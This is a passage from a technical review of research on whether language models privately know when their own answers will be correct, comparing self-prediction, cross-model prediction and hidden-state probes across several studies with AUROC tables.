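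Hiding the answer removes this advantage, because knowing that B is right doesn't reveal whether Llama will choose B. Qwen's lead in predicting Llama's correctness fell from 8.7 points to 0.6. A stronger model may still predict better because it may be better at judging which questions are hard.

### What the scores show about self-knowledge

Xiao and colleagues put more weight on accuracy than on AUROC. With the answer hidden, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

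These two figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Llama answered about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would have done about as well as either model.

AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it gives a slightly different picture. The table applies the formula for self-advantage to the published AUROCs, including those from the 2022 experiment:

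| Models compared | Answer | Average self-prediction | Average cross-prediction | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B (2022) | Hidden | 0.868 | 0.855 | +0.013 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | Hidden | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Hidden | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Hidden | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | Shown | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
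| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Shown | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

With the answer hidden, the self-advantage is positive for all four pairs, but never much more than one point. Chance could produce differences of this size. Xiao and colleagues report AUROCs of both 0.719 and 0.730 for Qwen2.5 7B predicting itself without the answer, a gap as large as most of the advantages in the table. The consistent sign is weak evidence of a small private signal, but one model appears in two pairs, so the results aren't fully independent.

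When the answer is shown, the self-advantage is negative. A model that has written a wrong answer usually lacks the knowledge to recognise it as wrong, while another model may have that knowledge. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", which introduced P(IK), also reported that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. If a model does no better than another model when the answer is shown, that is therefore poor evidence about its self-knowledge, because it could sense that it was unsure and still find fewer of its own mistakes than the other model does.

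### Predictions without training

Xiao and colleagues also tested five models without any fine-tuning, in case the training had hidden a private signal. Each model judged its own correctness and that of the other four. These are the AUROCs:

| Target model | Its own predictions | Average of the other four | Predictions by Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.770 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.823 |
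| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.677 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.641 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.587 | 0.687 | 0.822 |

Qwen3 8B was the best predictor for every target, and it did worse on itself than on any other model. Across the grid, self-predictions averaged 0.685 and cross-predictions 0.694. Xiao and colleagues point out that the choice of predictor mattered most. But some scores were above 0.8 without training, which is higher than their trained predictors reached on similar models when the answer was hidden. The predictors could therefore probably see the answers here. If so, the grid mostly measures how well each model can check an answer.

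*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a related comparison, also without training. On each of six benchmarks, the researchers asked a representative model 20 times whether it would answer correctly and used the share of "yes" responses as its confidence. They compared this with the average of one yes-or-no judgement from each of 20 different models. The group average predicted the representative model's correctness better in all but one case, which was nearly a tie.

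This shows that a model's stated confidence adds little beyond what a group of models can provide. The result is weaker evidence that the model has no private information, because a model could have some and still do worse than the group. Averaging over 20 models cancels many of their individual errors, while asking one model 20 times doesn't remove the errors it makes consistently.

### One predictor for eight models

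If a model has little advantage in predicting itself, records from other models might be just as useful for training. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 8B on the MMLU records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They call the result a Generalized Correctness Model. Its input is the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote the response.

They compared it with two alternatives. One is P(True), a form of self-reported confidence: the target model reads its own response, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the response is correct. The other is Qwen3 8B trained only on the target's record. These are the AUROCs:

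| Target model | Target's own P(True) | Trained on the target's record alone | Generalized Correctness Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini (not in the training data) | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B (not in the training data) | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the general predictor reached 0.890, compared with 0.807 for P(True) and 0.805 for confidence stated as a percentage. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.865, 0.707 and 0.738, in the same order. The paper's discussion suggests that Qwen3 8B stated the percentages instead of the target model, so the 0.805 and 0.738 may not be results for self-reports.

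The general predictor's large leads over P(True) are weak evidence about privileged knowledge, because it had trained on thousands of graded responses and the self-reports had no such training. Qwen3 8B trained to predict itself is a fairer comparison. It reached 0.835, and the general predictor, which started from the same model, reached 0.867. Adding seven other models' records therefore helped predict Qwen's own correctness. The general predictor had also seen about eight times as many graded responses, but most of the extra ones came from other models, so what it learned from them must apply across models.

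Some of this shared information comes from the questions. With the response hidden, the general predictor reached 0.781 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.735 for a predictor trained on Llama's record alone. The second predictor had evidently not learned everything about which questions are hard from a single model's record. The rest of the shared information comes largely from checking answers. When both predictors could see the letter the target had chosen, but not its explanation, their scores rose to 0.852 and 0.810. In that setting, removing the target model's name during training lowered the general predictor's score by only 0.005.

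### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Cross-prediction has given much clearer positive results for predictions about a model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second character of a completion or whether the next number in a sequence would be even. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict "u" as the second character. They used 30,000 training examples and tested the models on datasets not used in training.

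| Predictor | Accuracy in predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior about 15 percentage points more accurately than the other model did. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

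"Looking Inward" also describes an experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorised what it used to do.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out what they would write and then identifying the property they were asked about. This wouldn't be enough to predict correctness, because a model that predicts it would answer C must still determine whether C is right, and the researchers note that it has no direct access to the truth. Their result therefore shows that cross-prediction can detect private information, but leaves open whether models have any about their own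 correctness.

The advantage was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, and it disappeared when models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. On that task, Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. For properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

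In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did find that a model predicted the effect of hints on its own answers much better than another model did. They added lines such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions and trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen got 83.4% of these predictions exactly right, while Llama got 58.1%. When the models predicted how Qwen's output would change after an edit to its activations, Qwen got 64.0% right and Llama 54.1%.

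*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tests a much wider range of behaviours in models from the same two families. The paper's software looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt and runs the model again to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The predictor reads the original conversation and predicts whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

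They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such examples about Qwen and, separately, on the same number about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. All four predictors approached or matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation and had no training on the target's record. The predictors could therefore have learned most of what they did from the conversation alone, without access to the target's states.

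Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. The effect may be fragile. It may also need more training data when the behaviours are more varied, because both predictors must first learn the target's general tendencies, and private information might only help after that. The general correctness predictor gives some support to the second explanation, since it was still learning about question difficulty from the records of additional models.

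Research on how models explain and describe themselves is also divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 predicted another model's later behaviour better than that model did when both used a record of the model's past behaviour. Claude's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the later behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the model's own.

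Similar wording can also be mistaken for self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether models can predict which considerations their forecasts will depend on. A model's predictions might match its own considerations better because both are phrased similarly, so the researchers had one model rewrite both models' considerations in the same style. Self-knowledge then had a significant effect in two of six comparisons. Changing which model extracted the considerations from the forecasts had a larger effect, shifting scores by 6 to 14 points.

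### Whether fine-tuning hides a private signal

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it could weaken a private signal or make it out of date. The correctness labels describe the original model, while the predictor is a slightly different one. Binder and colleagues dealt with this by first training a model to predict itself, then using the trained model's behaviour as the target for both predictors. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* added a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The penalty raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.702 to 0.716.

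Fine-tuning doesn't always destroy private information, since Binder and colleagues still found a 15-point advantage after 30,000 examples. But it might not teach a model to use a weak signal. Topic and difficulty predict correctness fairly well, so a model can quickly reduce its errors by learning about them. Training may then do little to teach it a subtler cue in its own states, especially if the training is short, as it was for Xiao and colleagues, who went through their data only once.

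Tests without fine-tuning avoid this problem, but they depend on models' self-reports. Llama 3 70B's P(True) was only a little better than guessing, while a trained predictor given the same responses reached 0.849. A test that relies on such poor self-reports could miss a private signal even if the model had one. Probes avoid both problems because they use the hidden states directly and leave the model unchanged.

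### When two models lack the same facts

The third premise of the argument is also open to doubt. If the second model lacks the same facts as the target, it can use its own uncertainty in place of the target's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a direct connection between the models.

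A rough calculation shows how much this could hide. Suppose each of two models has a private sense of whether it knows an answer, and that this sense is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the models are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions. If the second model uses its own private sense to predict the first model's correctness, its accuracy will be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

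provided that its private sense is equally reliable whether or not the models differ. The first model leads by only four percentage points, even though both models have real self-knowledge. If both also use the same question-side information, the lead could shrink further.

If a second model predicts the first model's correctness on ordinary questions as well as the first does, this is good evidence that the first model's information about its correctness isn't exclusive to it, but weaker evidence that it can't sense what it knows. The second model works as a substitute only where both models succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* therefore looks at the questions on which they differ, and finds that a model's own states have an advantage of about 5% on factual questions.

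## Testing only the questions on which two models differ

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue that models often get the same questions right and wrong, and that this overlap could explain results such as the near tie that Xiao and colleagues found. They therefore score predictors only on questions that one of two models gets right and the other gets wrong.

### Public and private parts of a hidden state

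They describe a hidden state **h** as two parts joined together:

**h** ≈ **z**_public ⊕ **z**_private

The public and private parts closely match the question part *s*_Q and the model part *s*_M that Seo and colleagues describe. Ashuach and colleagues compare the target with other models of about its size instead of with a small encoder.

Their test compares probes that all predict the target model's correctness labels. A self-probe uses the target's own hidden states, and an external probe uses the hidden states of another model that has processed the same question. They call the difference the premium gap:

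premium gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

As with cross-prediction, a positive gap for one target may only mean that that target represents questions best. Positive gaps for every target are therefore better evidence of private information.

The main experiment used Google's Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each as a target and as a source of external probes. Qwen3-Embedding-8B served only as a source because it is an embedding model and doesn't answer questions. A follow-up added a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers took hidden states from the question's last token at every fifth layer and trained a logistic regression on each layer's states. Small neural networks gave similar results.

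### How agreement hides a private signal

On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. So if Gemma's hidden state contains a private signal of whether Gemma knows an answer, an external probe can use that signal as a stand-in for Llama's.

Gemma was the best external source in seven of nine factual comparisons with logistic regression, and in all nine with neural networks. Its hidden states may represent question difficulty better, or both models may have private signals, with Gemma's good enough to make Llama's redundant. Scores on the full datasets can't distinguish these explanations.

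Two models that are usually right will often agree by chance, so their agreement rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If two models each solved 90% of the GSM1K problems and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of them, which is about the rate that the GSM1K counts imply. On HotpotQA, two unrelated models that each got 40% of the questions right would agree on only 52%, but Gemma and Llama agreed on 84%. Base rates also mattered in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), where the measured rate at which pairs of models make the same false judgement fell from 30.2% to 13.3% after an adjustment for how readily the models call any claim true.

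To keep the external model's correctness from standing in for the target's, Ashuach and colleagues test each pair of models only on its disagreement subset, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The probes still train on all the questions. In the disagreement subset, the target is right exactly when the external model is wrong, so an external probe trained only on disagreements could do well by detecting the external model's failures and predicting that the target succeeds. Training on all the questions instead teaches the probe that the two models tend to succeed together, which is not true of the questions it is tested on.

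### Small gaps on facts and none in mathematics

The table shows the premium gap when Qwen3-32B is included, both as a target and as a rival to the other three. Two columns give the gap averaged over all the layers tested, and two give it at the best layer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Target | Dataset | Layer average, all questions | Layer average, disagreements | Best layer, all questions | Best layer, disagreements |
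|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Mintaka | +0.017* | +0.023 | +0.011 | +0.056* |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | +0.018* | +0.034* | +0.031* | +0.081* |
| Gemma 2 9B | HotpotQA | +0.021* | +0.025* | +0.024* | +0.035* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mintaka | +0.002 | +0.032* | −0.011 | +0.065* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | +0.000 | +0.018* | −0.007 | +0.030* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | −0.012 | +0.020* | −0.012 | +0.042* |
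| Qwen2.5 7B | Mintaka | −0.005 | +0.016 | +0.009 | +0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | −0.010 | +0.015* | −0.005 | +0.039* |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | −0.007 | +0.015* | +0.000 | +0.031* |
| Qwen3-32B | Mintaka | −0.014 | −0.000 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | −0.010 | +0.022* | +0.001 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA | −0.006 | +0.015* | −0.003 | +0.045* |

On the full datasets, only Gemma had a significant gap. Gemma was also the best at predicting the other models, so that gap probably comes from better representations in general. On the questions where two models differed, the layer-averaged gap was positive in 11 of 12 cases and significant in nine. Without Qwen3-32B as a comparison model, it was significant in all nine cases for the three main models.

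The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%. This appears to be a share of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect score, not a 0.05 difference in AUROC. For the three main models, the layer-averaged gaps in the table average 0.022, or 4.5% of that distance. The best-layer gaps average 0.046, or 9%.

Individual gaps of one or two points are unreliable. Gemma and Llama differed on 1,592 HotpotQA questions, and sampling error alone would shift an AUROC based on that many questions by more than a point. The significance test compares scores across ten splits of the data, but these splits share most of their training questions, so the test probably overstates significance. The consistent sign of the gaps is stronger evidence than any one result, although the same few models appear in many of the comparisons.

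Self-probes had no comparable advantage in mathematics. On the MATH disagreements, the gaps ranged from −0.011 to −0.004 averaged over layers, and from −0.007 to +0.011 at the best layer. On GSM1K, external probes did better than self-probes for all three main models. At the best layer, the gaps on disagreements were −0.145 for Gemma, −0.090 for Llama and −0.096 for Qwen2.5, while Qwen3-32B had a gap of +0.015. None of these four gaps was significant, and the main models' pairs had only 142 to 216 disagreements each.

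Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can see. Timing may also matter. The probes used the hidden state from before the models began their reasoning, which could run to 2,048 tokens before they reached an answer. If a model fails because of a slip halfway through its reasoning, that earlier hidden state may contain no trace of the failure. A factual answer comes almost immediately, so the model may already have retrieved the fact, or failed to, by the end of the question.

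### Deeper layers and familiar names

The layer-by-layer results fit this picture of retrieval. On factual disagreements, the gap was around zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive starting somewhere around layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the network. Early layers mostly encode wording and grammar, so a self-probe should have no advantage there. The absence of an early advantage also suggests that the test doesn't automatically favour self-probes. On MATH the gap stayed near zero throughout, and on GSM1K it was negative at most depths.

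Another experiment tested how much of the prediction comes from the names and nouns in a question. Software extracted these words from each question and put them into a sentence beginning "This text discusses". The Mintaka question about which director of *Goodfellas* attended New York University's film school would become little more than a list of the film, the university and the word "director". The target model processed this sentence, and a probe used the resulting hidden state to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

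The stripped questions retained 75.0% of the original probe's advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, 73.5% on HotpotQA and 53.7% on Mintaka. They retained 75.6% on MATH, probably because words like "eigenvalue" indicate the topic and therefore the likely difficulty. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to about 0.49, because a phrase like "savings account" doesn't indicate how hard the arithmetic is.

Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the concepts drives much of the prediction on factual questions. That familiarity can be public, since any model trained on enough text could recognise that *Goodfellas* is famous. It can also be private, since only the target's states would show whether the target has stored much about an obscure film. The experiment used all the questions, so it can't show which kind accounts for the gap on the disagreement subsets. Repeating it on those subsets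 would help.

### What opposite labels do to an external probe

Testing only on disagreements makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, though this argument goes beyond what Ashuach and colleagues say. On these questions, the target is right exactly when the external model is wrong. But an external probe trained on the full dataset has learned that the two models tend to get the same questions right. If it detects that the external model will answer correctly, it predicts that the target will too, and on disagreements that prediction is always wrong.

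Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the external model's private signal predicts that model's success correctly 70% of the time. On the disagreements, a probe that uses only this signal predicts the target's correctness with 30% accuracy, and its AUROC is 0.30 if the signal is equally reliable for right and wrong answers. A self-probe that had learned nothing would have an AUROC of 0.50. The premium gap would then be 0.20, even though the target's states contained no private information. If the target had an equally good private signal, the self-probe would score 0.70 and the gap would be 0.40.

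In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) observed a similar reversal. Lu asked four models whether their own answers were correct. Lu then took a direction that separated right from wrong answers in one subject, such as mathematics, and tested it on answers the model had misjudged in another, such as films. In all eight tests, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged wrong. Although the direction was trained only on correctness labels, it followed the model's own judgement, which usually agrees with those labels. The probes' input included the answers, so the experiment concerns detection, but the cause of the reversal is the same.

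The published figures suggest that something like this affects the premium gap. Ashuach and colleagues report both the gap and the share of the remaining distance it closes, which is enough to recover the approximate scores:

external AUROC = 1 − gap / share closed

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe beat the best external probe by 0.034, which is 6.8% of the distance from the external probe's score to a perfect score of 1. The external probe therefore scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53, though rounding makes both scores uncertain by about 0.02. The scores are averaged over layers and cover only the questions on which the models disagree. TriviaQA is one of the two datasets where every target model had a significant gap.

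| Target | TriviaQA, external | TriviaQA, self | HotpotQA, external | HotpotQA, self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

In three of these eight cases, the self-probe did no better than guessing and came out ahead only because the external probe did even worse. Even the best self-probes were only about seven points above chance. A self-probe could do that well using public information alone, for example by learning which topics the target is unusually good at.

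The positive gap still suggests that some model has a private signal, though it doesn't measure how strong that signal is in any particular target. If no model had private information, each probe could use only public features, and the gap should favour whichever model represented them best. It would then be positive for some targets and negative for others, as it was on the full datasets. On factual disagreements, however, it was positive for almost every target. If external probes fell behind because they were detecting their own models' success, that would also imply a private signal, since those models' states would contain information about their own success that the target's states lacked.

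### Harder questions and noisier labels

Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreements are harder to predict and this might favour self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should lower both probes' scores equally, whereas external probes' scores fall more. They do fall more, but the difference is small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's layer-averaged score fell from about 0.75 on all questions to 0.53 on disagreements, and the best external probe's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Ashuach and colleagues also don't address the two models' opposite labels on these questions, which would make external probes' scores fall more even if the target had no private signal.

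When only disagreements are kept, a model can also be right more often on hard problems than on easy ones. As an invented example, suppose model A solves 80% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, model B solves 95% and 40%, and their errors are unrelated within each difficulty level. When they disagree, A is right 17% of the time on easy problems and 39% of the time on hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, a probe that predicts A will succeed on the easy ones would have an AUROC of 0.39 on the disagreements. Something similar may have happened to Llama on MATH, where the recovered scores are about 0.38 for the self-probe and 0.39 for the best external probe.

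Grading errors, such as those caused by incomplete answer keys, also matter more on these subsets. If two models appear to disagree on 20% of questions, and 3% of each model's labels are wrong at random, about a quarter of those disagreements would come from grading errors.

Even a real disagreement may not reflect missing knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for multiple-choice questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they should if the questions require the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. The datasets in *Masked by Consensus* don't ask for letters, but other answering habits could make two models that have stored the same facts differ on a question.

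An embedding model would be a useful check because it doesn't answer questions, so a probe has no success of the model's own to detect. On the full datasets, self-probes had a small advantage over Qwen3-Embedding-8B on factual questions and none in mathematics. The tables for the disagreement subsets compare the target only with models that answer questions. An embedding model has no correctness labels, so it can't form such a subset with a target, but the researchers could still score it on the questions where, for example, Gemma and Llama differ.

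Researchers could also train an external probe on Qwen2.5's states to predict whether Llama answers correctly. Where Gemma and Llama differ, one is right and the other is wrong, so Qwen must have the same label as one of them. If Qwen matches each about equally often, detecting its own success would neither help nor hurt the probe in predicting Llama's. If Llama's self-probe then outperformed the external probe, that would be better evidence that the private information is in Llama's own states.

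## Keeping the question fixed and changing the answer or the model

The controls so far all compare different questions, so researchers have to estimate or remove what the questions reveal. Keeping the question the same is more direct. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers one question several times may be right on some attempts and wrong on others. In a within-question comparison, researchers pair a right answer with a wrong one to the same question and check which the probe scores higher.

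Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right three times. Matching each right answer with the wrong one gives three pairs. If the AUROC is calculated only from such pairs, the topic predictor in the science and history example would score exactly 0.5, because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

Most experiments on hallucination prediction probe the hidden state at the question's last token. The model has written nothing at that point, so the hidden state and the probe's prediction are the same on every attempt. Comparing two attempts at the same question can therefore only test probes that use hidden states from after the model has begun to respond. Even then, any difference between the hidden states comes from the tokens the model has chosen, so researchers also need to check whether a predictor given only the text does as well as the probe.

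### The first 48 tokens of an answer

Jan Kirin made this comparison in the November 2026 version of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The target model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs each token through the same layers repeatedly, in this case four times. Kirin gave it logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to label true, false or unknown. The model answered each puzzle four times.

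In earlier versions of the work, the probe used everything the model had written before its final-answer line. Kirin later found that 56% of the usable answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could succeed by checking a conclusion instead of predicting one. The GSM8K test had another leak. Kirin had tried to hide the answer by cutting the text where the correct number first appeared, so where the text ended depended on whether the model had reached that number.

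The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of each answer and excludes answers that state a conclusion in those tokens. On the first set of puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence (the average and lowest log-probabilities of those tokens). These scores still come from comparing answers to different puzzles. The number of reasoning steps a puzzle required and the length of its prompt alone reached 0.686.

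Kirin then collected answers to 1,164 further puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle, such as its length and number of rules, to the token confidence. The within-question scores come from 73 pairs of answers to 43 puzzles:

| Predictor | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| All of these together | 0.734 | 0.69 |
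| Fine-tuned model reading the same text | 0.701 | 0.72 |

Across questions, token confidence and the puzzle's features predicted success as well as the hidden states did. When two answers to the same question are compared, the puzzle's features are the same for both, so they can't be used to tell which answer is right. The probe still gave the right answer the higher score in 54 of the 73 pairs (74%, 95% confidence interval 64% to 83%), so it was using something other than difficulty.

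Whatever the probe detected was also visible in the text. The fine-tuned model in the table, DeBERTa, did about as well as the probe, and a word counter reached 75%. The probe seems to have detected signs that the model was rushing, which a reader might notice too. In a larger set of 237 pairs from the same puzzles, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one 78% of the time. The probe correctly ranked 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer finished sooner, but only 52% of the others.

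Kirin calls two other results unresolved because they are compatible with either chance or a modest effect. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. Wrong answers there did not tend to come sooner than right ones, which fits the idea that the probe had relied on how soon an answer came. On a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%.

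Another of Kirin's probes, which learned to predict the option the model would choose, shows how much question-side information a hidden state can hold. On 155 wrong answers, it predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the model's choice only 17% of the time. The correct option follows from the puzzle alone, so any good reasoner could find it without access to the model.

### Programs that pass or fail their tests

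Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, applied the comparison to diffusion language models, which fill in and revise a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Six models wrote short programs, and the researchers kept only problems that a model had solved on some attempts and failed on others. For all six models, the probe ranked passing attempts above failing ones more often than chance, with peak scores from about 0.68 to 0.82.

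The probe on the hidden states had no consistent advantage over a confidence measure based on the model's token probabilities. With DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 0.842 and the confidence measure 0.838. With Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and the confidence measure 0.703. The DiffuCoder result comes from 95 attempts at only 19 problems. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same scores they report, which favours the probe.

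These probes used hidden states from finished programs, so they are evidence about detection. They could also have picked up differences in style between good and bad code. To check this, the researchers made small edits to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared versions that still passed the tests with versions that failed. DiffuCoder's probe separated the two with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks, so it seems to reflect what the code does. But another model reading the same code might represent the code's errors just as well, and the experiment had no external probe to test this.

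### Facts the model never gets right

The within-question comparison removes difficulty, but it also removes stable ignorance. If a model has never stored the date of an obscure treaty, it will get the date wrong every time, so there is no right answer to pair with a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that the model is right on any one attempt, the chance that four attempts include both a right and a wrong answer is

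1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴

This is 88% when *p* is one half, 8% when it is 2%, and zero when the model can never produce the answer.

Most questions don't produce a usable pair. Only 130 of the 1,164 further logic puzzles did, partly because the test excludes answers with early conclusions. On GSM8K, 93 of 2,000 problems did. DiffuCoder had mixed results on 19 of 120 programming problems.

A lucky guess doesn't solve this. If a model guesses the treaty's date correctly once, there is a pair to compare, but a signal that the model had never stored the date would be the same on both attempts and produce a tie. The comparison can't detect anything that stays constant between attempts, whether it belongs to the question or the model. It can test whether a model's state reflects how an attempt is going, but not whether it reflects which facts the model has stored.

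### Teaching a model new facts

To test whether a model knows which facts it has stored, researchers can teach it a new fact and compare its self-assessment on the same question before and after. The question's wording and topic stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in the self-assessment. The training might still change the model's confidence in general, so the experiment also needs questions about facts the model was not taught.

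Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about invented events, which it could not have encountered before. They asked it each question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. They then calculated

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of "yes" replies for questions the model got right, *F* is the share for questions it got wrong, and *z* is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A score of 0 means that the replies reveal nothing about which answers are right.

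The teaching raised accuracy from 1.45% to 51.64%, but *d*′ stayed low, at 0.23 before and 0.20 after. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width, 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56. The published figures imply that the model said it knew the answer to about 23% of the questions before the teaching and at least 45% afterwards. These claims became more common, but they barely distinguished the facts the model had learned from those it hadn't.

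Park and colleagues then trained the model to assess its own knowledge, using ordinary trivia questions. On the invented events, *d*′ rose to 0.65, and they conclude that the model was drawing on its internal states. However, its self-assessments matched its actual results on only 48.97% of the questions. Always saying "no" would have matched on 48.91%, the share of questions it got wrong. These figures and the reported *d*′ imply that the model said "yes" to fewer than one question in a hundred, so the 0.65 depends on very few replies.

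A second experiment includes the comparison with untaught facts. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, trained three models on Wikipedia material about some PopQA subjects and left out others as controls. They measured how hard it was to change the models' answers instead of asking the models what they knew. They found the word that the last ten layers were closest to producing, then added that word's direction to the hidden states or subtracted it from them, increasing the strength until the answer changed. The "margin" is the smallest strength that changed the answer. Across five datasets, right answers had larger margins than wrong ones, and the margin predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.75.

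Here is what happened after the training:

| Model | Accuracy on taught subjects | Change in margin, taught | Change in margin, controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1% to 55.4% | +0.018 | −0.006 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% to 32.8% | +0.018 | +0.016 | +0.002 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.1% to 43.0% | +0.007 | −0.002 | +0.009 |

Llama and Qwen differ only once the controls are considered. Llama's margin increase was specific to the subjects it had been taught. Qwen's margin rose almost as much for subjects it had not been taught, so most of its increase probably came from the training in general.

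Learning about a subject also makes its name more familiar, which could make answers more stable even if the model had not learned the fact being asked about. Llama's results provide a partial check. On questions about taught subjects, the average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 where the model newly got the answer right, but fell slightly, from 0.040 to 0.036, where it still got the answer wrong. The margin therefore seems to depend on learning the fact, not just on familiarity with the name. A stricter test would teach a model other facts about the same subject and leave out the one in the question.

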